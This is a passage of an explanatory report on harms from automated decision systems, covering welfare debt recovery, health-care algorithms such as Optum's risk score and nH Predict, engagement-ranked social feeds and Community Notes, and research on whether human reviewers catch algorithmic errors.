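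These causes multiply, so no fixed percentage of the blame belongs to each. Total losses equal the number of people a scheme checks, times the share its rule gets wrong, times the share of the wrongly accused who fail to clear themselves, times the average amount each of them loses. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 people, its rule is wrong about half of them, 60 per cent of those can't disprove the result, and each loses 2,000 dollars. Then 30,000 people lose 60 million dollars between them. Halving any one of the four numbers would halve the total, and halving all four would cut it by fifteen sixteenths.

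Replacing officials with software mainly increased the number of people checked, and in Michigan it seems to have increased the error rate too. Policies such as Michigan's fourfold penalty and the Dutch requirement of full repayment determined how much each person lost. The Dutch scheme affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but the sums were so large that some families lost their homes.

All five agencies made claimants prove the agency wrong. They treated a mismatch or a missing document as proof against the claimant, and silence or a lost payslip as confirmation. This did the most harm to people least able to respond, such as those who had moved, were ill or couldn't read the letter well. It also kept the agencies from discovering their mistakes, because their records didn't distinguish people who gave up and paid from people who owed the money. An agency that counts recovered debts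 will record both as successes.

An automated system can use a mismatch to start an inquiry. The Australian agency could have used its software to find mismatches and then asked employers for fortnightly pay before raising any debt, as staff had once been able to do. HMRC's employment check cost it almost nothing. Sassa could have kept paying the grant while it asked about an unusual deposit. These designs give more of the work to the agency, which has more time and more records than the claimant. The drawback is that the state would pay some people who don't qualify and recover less money from them later.

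Someone usually noticed what the design of these schemes had left out, although critics had warned that it would go undetected in a process where no person reviewed cases. Tribunal members, law clinics, an in-house lawyer and Sassa's own staff all identified the errors, often years before the agency acted, but they saw them outside the decision process or had no power over the rule. Claimants lacked contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, whether they faced Dutch officials or Michigan's software. Britain did better because parents could prove their residence quickly and HMRC could return to a working procedure from its own trial.

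Reversing the burden of proof would not help everyone. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the campaigners' estimate that about 14 per cent of eligible South Africans have no internet access, so they can neither fill in the online form nor answer questions online. The campaigners also say that between 10 and 15 per cent of those whom Sassa approves go unpaid each month, a range that the government did not dispute in the High Court. Sassa explained that some had not supplied correct bank details or phone numbers. Sassa had already approved these people under the automated rules, but someone would have to find them to pay them.

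## What happens when software decides how much care a person gets?

People could eventually use payslips to prove that the Australian and Michigan agencies had miscalculated their earnings. No document records how much care a person needs, yet American hospitals, insurers and public programmes use software to estimate it. The estimate may be too low because the designers had the software predict the wrong thing, because the software contains an error, or because somebody earns more when patients get less care. Correcting the code would fix only the second of these problems.

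### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals offer their sickest patients extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software that scores patients. One product scored about 70 million people a year, according to slides published by SCAN Health Plan, an insurer. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

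*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large university hospital. It compared each patient's score with their health, measured by the number of chronic illnesses and by test results such as blood pressure. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

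The software did not use race. The gap arose because it scored patients by predicted cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about 1,800 dollars a year less in this hospital. Suppose two women both have diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure. One sees a specialist every three months, and the other can't get time off work and goes once a year. The second woman has smaller bills, so the software ranks her as healthier. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races, so a hospital that checked the scores against the next year's bills would have found nothing wrong.

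Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They got this figure by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. No real predictor could do that, because it would have to know in advance who would be ill, so they also trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic illnesses, which is nearly double but still well below 46.5 per cent.

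The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy for need, because doctors can only record illnesses in people who come to the clinic. Cost can be a reasonable target for a programme that aims to save money by preventing hospital stays, but the hospitals were using the score to decide who needed help. Doctors could enrol patients whose scores fell below the automatic cut-off, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

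The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted illness with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Journalists identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and New York's regulators told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it.

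### From a questionnaire to a number of hours

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people on low incomes to dress, wash and eat at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set the hours. After that, a nurse still visited and completed a questionnaire of nearly 300 questions, but software set the hours. It used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. A few changed answers could move someone into another group and take away hours of help every week, even if their condition was the same.

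Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018. The people who sued the state said the change had reduced their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to a summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the 2017 Arkansas Supreme Court ruling that upheld a temporary order in their favour.

Some of the cuts were mistakes. Lecher reported that the company installing the system had used a version that ignored diabetes-related problems. The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, giving hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few. The lawsuit exposed these errors. In another case an assessor, not the software, made the mistake, recording that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was gone.

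Correcting the code would have helped the people it had misclassified, but others had lost hours because the system was working as designed. Brant Fries, who helped to develop the method, told Lecher that its purpose was to share out the available care fairly, not to calculate how many hours a person ideally needs. That is a reasonable aim when money is short, but a fair share may still be too little for someone who can't get out of bed without a carer.

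In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he found that the public notice had failed to explain the nature and significance of the change, so the department had to adopt the rule properly first. He did not rule that the hours were wrong. The department passed an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held it in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two in 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

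The state could not simply give the decision back to the nurses. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official wrote that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". This worry has some basis, since two nurses may give the same person different hours. In 2019 Arkansas instead adopted another algorithmic system, which found 30 per cent of participants ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought both systems. Many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay 460,000 dollars and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts* (2023).

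### Predicted days in a nursing home

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, lets members choose a private insurer. The government pays these Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member, so they generally keep what they don't spend on care. They often require *prior authorisation*, meaning approval before they pay for a treatment.

In 2022 Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit, filed in 2023, over nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where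 It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports the lawsuit's allegation that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time but only about 0.2 per cent appealed. The article adds that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

Such a target would do harm even if the predictions were right on average. Suppose five similar patients need 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30 days in a nursing home. The average is 17 days, so 17 is a good prediction for the group. But if managers turn that prediction into a limit and the insurer stops paying for everyone at 17 days, the two patients who recover most slowly lose coverage 3 and 13 days too early.

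UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It called that claim a "faulty premise" in court, and it has said publicly that the tool only helps staff advise families and nursing homes about the care a patient may need. A judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The central question in court is therefore who made the decisions, not whether the predictions were accurate.

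The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, its internal AI review board, staff incentives and projected savings. The company may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether managers pressed staff to follow the predictions, but probably not whether the software contains errors like those in Arkansas. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

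A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The health department's inspector general then examined decisions on nursing-home admissions that 19 insurers had made in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of all denials. Insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed, and 97 per cent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

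If naviHealth's patients appeal as often as others, 1,000 requests lead to 140 denials and about 25 appeals, of which 24 succeed. At least 17 per cent of the denials are therefore overturned, and the other 115 or so are never reviewed. The 97 per cent success rate on appeal can't be applied to these, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some win by sending documents that the first reviewer never saw. Connole (2026) reports in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* that the insurers' trade body responded sharply to the findings.

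The insurers' policies or incentives seem to matter too, because their denial rates are also high where the tool isn't used. In a companion report, described by the American Hospital Association, the inspector general found that UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS refused stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals at significantly higher rates than other insurers. A sworn statement to the Minnesota court says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital. According to CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, the Senate investigators found a record of a 2022 meeting at which CVS judged that requiring fewer authorisations would cost it too much.

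### Contractors who earn money from refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorisation for very little. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, started a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state uses AI to check requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. If doctors don't request approval first, their claims are reviewed before Medicare pays.

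CMS has good reason to look at some of these services. Average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about 2,300 dollars in 2019 to 21,200 in 2024, according to research by the health policy organisation KFF, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Doctors in traditional Medicare also earn more when they provide more services, so they have an incentive to overtreat. CMS says the trial leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies. It also says only licensed clinicians can recommend refusing payment, so on paper a human is involved in every refusal.

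The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, puts the share at up to 20 per cent. At that rate, a company earns 1,000 dollars for refusing a 5,000-dollar procedure and nothing for approving it. The company loses the payment if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also lowers payments for slow or inaccurate work, but EFF reports from the records that poor scores reduce them by only 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave the company at least 900 dollars in this example.

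Appeals deter wrongful refusals only if people use them. If patients appealed and won as often as in the nursing-home figures, a company would lose its fee on about 17 per cent of refusals (0.18 × 0.95) and keep it on the rest. CMS's actuary warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

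Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its work. CMS says companies should answer within 72 hours, but one answer took 83 days. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a refusal and another four weeks for an approval.

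Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, made the opposite choice. A month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Approvals in Ohio were automatic at first, but by March doctors there were complaining of long waits. Both contractors are paid under the same scheme, so the incentive alone can't explain the difference between Ohio and Washington.

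Use of the listed services has fallen. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent relative to earlier levels. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped offering useless procedures, and some patients may have given up waiting.

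In June 2026 members of Congress asked CMS for each state's approval, refusal and appeal rates, according to a letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026). Those rates would show how often patients contest a refusal, but not how many uncontested refusals were wrong. To estimate that, CMS could have independent clinicians judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without seeing the company's decisions. If most of the errors were wrong refusals, CMS should first suspect the payment scheme, but if they were split between approvals and refusals, or clustered around one diagnosis, it should first suspect the software.

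## What do automatically ranked feeds do in a divided society?

Welfare and insurance software decides about one person at a time. The software that ranks posts on a social network makes a much smaller decision, which post a user sees next, but makes it billions of times a day. If its designers choose a bad objective, the effect may therefore be visible only in how groups of users come to regard each other. People design the ranking, and moderators remove some posts afterwards, but no editor picks the posts each user sees.

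### How a post earns its place

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. For each post, the software estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways, multiplies each probability by the points assigned to that reaction and adds up the results. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

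Suppose a river divides a town whose two sides have distrusted each other for generations. One resident posts that the footbridge has reopened, and another posts that everyone on the far bank is a thief. The points below are four of those Twitter published with its code that April, and the probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Points | Chance for the footbridge post | Chance for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
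| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Hide the post, or mute or block its author | −74 | 0% | 0.2% |
| **Score** | | **0.14** | **0.30** |

The insult scores twice as high, mostly because people reply to it. A reply earns the same points whether it agrees, objects or threatens. The formula does penalise posts that people hide, but most people who dislike an insult don't hide it. The formula also leaves out how well the two banks get on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a content-ranking system to illustrate this kind of incomplete objective. Hostile posts don't always score highest, since a footbridge post that started a long conversation would outscore the insult.

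### Myanmar

By mid-2018 about 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, although the company had no staff or office there, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Facebook commissioned the assessment from BSR, a non-profit organisation that advises companies. For many people Facebook was the internet, and they had come online in the previous few years, in a country with deep-rooted prejudice against Muslims.

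In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) concluded that senior generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had already told the Council that social media played a "determining role" in the conflict, Time reported in March 2018.

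Much of the hatred was organised. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. According to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), the investigators found clear evidence that the military had secretly run the hate campaign through a network of pages.

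The ranking's contribution is harder to determine. *The Role of Social Media is Significant* (2018), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, argues that Facebook's algorithms promoted hateful posts because posts that draw on anger and fear do better. That is plausible, but the army's pages would have reached their followers in an unranked feed too, and nobody ran an experiment in Myanmar to separate the effect of ranking from that of following the pages. BSR concluded that people were using Facebook to incite violence, but that the link between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

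The case against Facebook's moderation is much clearer. Local organisations in Myanmar had been warning the company since 2012. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts in early 2015 could speak Burmese. BSR counted more than 60 Burmese and Myanmar-focused staff by autumn 2018, but some of the local groups that reported posts felt that Facebook had outsourced the work to them. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), a Facebook manager accepted that the company had not done enough before 2018. By the time this was published, the company had hired 99 native speakers as reviewers, about one for every 200,000 users.

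Software could not easily fill the gap, because most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, which encodes Burmese letters differently from the international standard, Unicode. A detection program could therefore receive the same word in two forms. Even so, Warofka reports that, of the hate speech Facebook acted on, the share it found before anyone reported it rose from 13 per cent in late 2017 to 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2018, when it acted on about 64,000 posts. These figures do not measure how much hate speech stayed up.

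Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* shows that the problem persists a decade after the campaigns. Over a year of monitoring, the group found 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that amounted to hate speech under international standards.

### Testing the ranking itself

Milli and colleagues separated the effect of ranking from users' own choice of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the ten posts that the engagement ranking put first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the posts in random order, without being told which set each came from.

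Posts chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed more hostility towards the other political side than posts in the chronological set, by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary). Among political posts, those chosen by the ranking also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked posts, by 0.17 standard deviations. They liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but valued the political posts the ranking picked less than those in the chronological set. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so what people did differed from what they said they wanted.

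Milli and colleagues simulated the obvious repair by building a third feed from the posts each person said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. In the river town, a feed built from residents' stated preferences might show people on each bank fewer insults aimed at them, but still show them insults aimed at the other bank.

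The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement. When users wanted two posts equally, the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher. Hostility fell sharply, and readers did not see more posts from their own side. A feed could therefore be less hostile and still match what users wanted, but the ranking had to favour less hostile posts deliberately.

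During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics test whether removing the ranking from feeds changes users' attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed the newest posts first to some of the more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. Those users spent much less time there, but the researchers found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party up to three months later. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change political attitudes either.

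Such experiments usually need the platform's permission, which platforms rarely give (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*) avoided the need for permission by writing a browser extension that intercepted the feed on X and reordered it within about three seconds. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

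A language model scored each political post on eight traits, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these traits counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the extension changed their feeds. After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another, for a week in the summer of 2024. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed, and 1,256 people finished the study.

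Participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these differences with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

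A shift of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is small, and the margins of error run almost to zero. One group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23 per cent more, yet the two shifts were about equally large. The study is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to predict how much a given reduction in hostile posts would achieve. It also did not measure whether the effect lasted beyond the following day.

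### How these findings fit together

The X experiment and the earlier Meta research tested different changes, so their results may not conflict, although Science Media Centre Spain (2025) presented them as contradictory. In the Meta research, people with a chronological feed saw less abusive language on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. The effects of these changes could have cancelled out. On X, Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed as it was.

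The studies also measured feelings at different times. Milli and colleagues asked people straight after each post, whereas the Meta researchers asked about general attitudes weeks later. In the X experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. A post can annoy someone briefly without changing their lasting attitudes towards other people. Critics of the Meta study later pointed out that the company had also adjusted its normal ranking during the 2020 election to limit misinformation, so the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually careful ranked one.

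None of these experiments could detect how ranking affects what people write. If insults spread well, a politician in the river town learns to write them, and residents who have switched to a chronological feed will read them too. Because this effect reaches both groups in an experiment that changes individual readers' feeds, comparing the groups can't show whether it is large or negligible.

Milli and colleagues found that the ranking favoured hostile posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. Two things may explain the difference. Political posts of any kind got more engagement than non-political posts, so a ranking that promotes politics will also promote hostility. X's filter had also already selected the posts that Piccardi's participants saw. If the filter shows mild posts only when it predicts they will get as much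 engagement as hostile ones, the two kinds will get similar engagement in the feed.

No editor chose the posts in any of these feeds, including the chronological one and the one that made people slightly warmer. The results differed because the software had different objectives. A language model processing thousands of posts without supervision could take a social division into account once researchers had specified what to look for.

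### Scoring by agreement across the divide

A platform can promote content that people on both sides approve of, instead of pushing hostile posts down. X's Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, does this for corrections but doesn't change how posts are ranked. Volunteers write short notes under posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not, and software decides which notes the public sees.

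At first a note appeared if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were helpful, which let a large enough camp outvote the other. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, describe the replacement. It codes a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as follows:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

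The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way. The software infers the viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without data on who is a Democrat or a Republican, by finding the values that best predict the existing ratings. The note term is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain, and only this term decides whether a note appears. The public sees a note if its term is 0.40 or above. The software labels it unhelpful at −0.08 or below and "needs more ratings" in between.

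Suppose someone in the river town posts that the council spends twice as much on the west bank as on the east. Ninety raters live on the east bank and have viewpoint +1, and ten live on the west bank and have viewpoint −1. The overall mean is 0.4 and all the rater terms are 0. Volunteers propose three notes.

| Note | Helpful, east | Helpful, west | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
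|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "West-bankers always grab more than their share" | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The council's accounts, with a jibe at the west bank | 100% | 40% | 94% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The council's accounts alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |

For the insult, the model predicts 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for an east-bank rater and 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for a west-bank one. Both match the ratings exactly. The insult's popularity depends almost entirely on the rater's viewpoint, so its note term is low. The old 84 per cent rule would have published the insult and the jibe and rejected the plain accounts. The new rule publishes only the accounts, because in this example the ten west-bank raters count for as much as the ninety from the east.

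The real calculation is stricter because it penalises large values, and it penalises a large note term five times as heavily as a large viewpoint. So if either could explain a note's popularity, the calculation attributes it to viewpoint.

In an April 2022 survey, people who saw notes selected this way were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone, with no significant difference between the parties. In a separate trial during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw the notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the posts. In an earlier survey comparing the two rules, notes chosen by the new rule cut agreement with misleading posts by 41 per cent, against 22 per cent for the old rule, and the gain in perceived helpfulness was largest among Republicans. Twitter ran these studies on its own product, but outside researchers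 have since found effects too.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that attaching a note reduced later reposts by about 46 per cent, but reduced total reposts over a post's whole life by only about 11 per cent. The ratio of these figures suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts came before the note.

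Part of the delay comes from the method itself, which needs ratings from both camps. A note needed at least five ratings to get a score, and in Birdwatch's first 45 weeks the median note received four. Of the 15,368 notes written, 5,787 received a final score.

Many notes never reach the threshold. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. Ordinary users saw no note on 209 of them. Under the rule, if half the raters reject a correct note because it embarrasses their side, it stays at "needs more ratings" while the post spreads. The system will therefore often do nothing where people are most divided, though it also avoids publishing one side's propaganda under the platform's name.

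Other companies have copied the approach anyway. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with community notes. It built its first version on X's published algorithm. A bad rating from a fact-checker used to reduce how widely a post spread on Facebook, but a note does not. TikTok started a similar feature, Footnotes, the same year. In July 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes. This may produce notes faster, but each one must still wait for human raters to agree.

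The method also detects only the division that shows up among its raters. Wojcik and colleagues gave each person a single viewpoint number because a second one barely improved predictions on their American data. This is reasonable for a country with one dominant political divide. Developers who combine conflicting human judgements to train language models must also choose which groups to count.

A formula that favours notes rated well by people on both sides of a divide could have failed badly in Myanmar in 2017. Few of the raters would have been Rohingya, and the software might have identified the main divide as the one between, say, supporters of the army and supporters of the elected government. A note that slandered the Rohingya could have pleased both groups and so received a high score.

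## Does putting a person back in the loop prevent the harm?

When an automated system harms people, the usual remedy is to put a human back in the loop. Green collected 41 laws, proposed laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

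All these documents rely on people being able to tell when software is wrong. Green surveyed the research and concluded that they usually can't. He also argues that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe. Allegheny County has answered critics of its child-neglect tool by pointing out that supervisors have full discretion over each call. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. If supervisors and judges rarely catch a tool's mistakes, their presence protects the agency and the vendor more than the public, and whoever approved a bad decision takes the blame.

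Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "loop". It suits a remotely operated machine, where the operator sees through sensors what each instruction did and can correct the next one. Decisions about benefits lack this feedback, and a caseworker who approves a refusal may never learn what happened to the family. The word also confuses controlling a system with merely being kept informed, which people also call being "in the loop". Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", on the model of "greenwashing", for talk of a human in the loop that makes a system sound safe when the person has no evident effect on its decisions.

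An arrangement can have a misleading name and still work. Experiments on human reviewers are better evidence, and many of them are discouraging.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow a wrong answer despite evidence against it. When London police used live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were, according to Green.

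The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first paid more than 500 people in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

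In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. They earned more if the person they chose had done well. About a third chose alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's grades. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

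The professionals followed the two kinds of model equally often. Those who chose without a model's grades favoured women over men. Those who saw the fair model's grades did not show this preference, and those who saw the generic model's grades favoured men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

None of the participants followed the advice closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the advice pushed every choice slightly in the same direction, which was enough to reverse the overall preference between men and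 women. The payment may also have mattered, since it gave people a reason to accept a discriminatory model that predicted well. Real employers often give their staff the same reason, and in later interviews the participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people closely followed biased hiring advice. Its 528 participants screened equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, with recommendations from a simulated language model whose racial preferences the researchers had set. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral model, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a biased model, they favoured the same group as the model in up to 90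 per cent of cases. The TechRepublic headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* presents this maximum as the normal rate.

Study design helps explain the difference. When two applicants are equally good, a screener loses nothing by taking the model's suggestion. Nobody could fault any single choice, so the bias is visible only across many choices. The professionals in the European experiment saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, so they had other grounds for choosing.

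People don't necessarily correct the worst advice more often, either. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people took a recommendation for a prediction task from either an algorithm or another, equally accurate participant. They chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, possibly because people who don't know the answer can't distinguish a large error from a small one. Being able to adjust the recommendations also lowered the accuracy of the final decisions.

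Experts with more information may be harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a selective American university's 2022 admissions round. The researchers trained two models on the university's past decisions, one using a single year and the other two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, from 1 to 10, to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw.

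Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in when officers saw the higher score, a difference that chance could easily explain. The officers also had recommendation letters, which the models did not use, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. A modest influence is still possible. About 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so 0.42 points would mean about a tenth more admissions, and the margin of error includes increases of up to roughly a quarter. The experiment can't show whether officers correct mistakes that both models make. Both learned from the same university's decisions, so they may underrate the same kinds of applicant.

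### How many errors a reviewer adds

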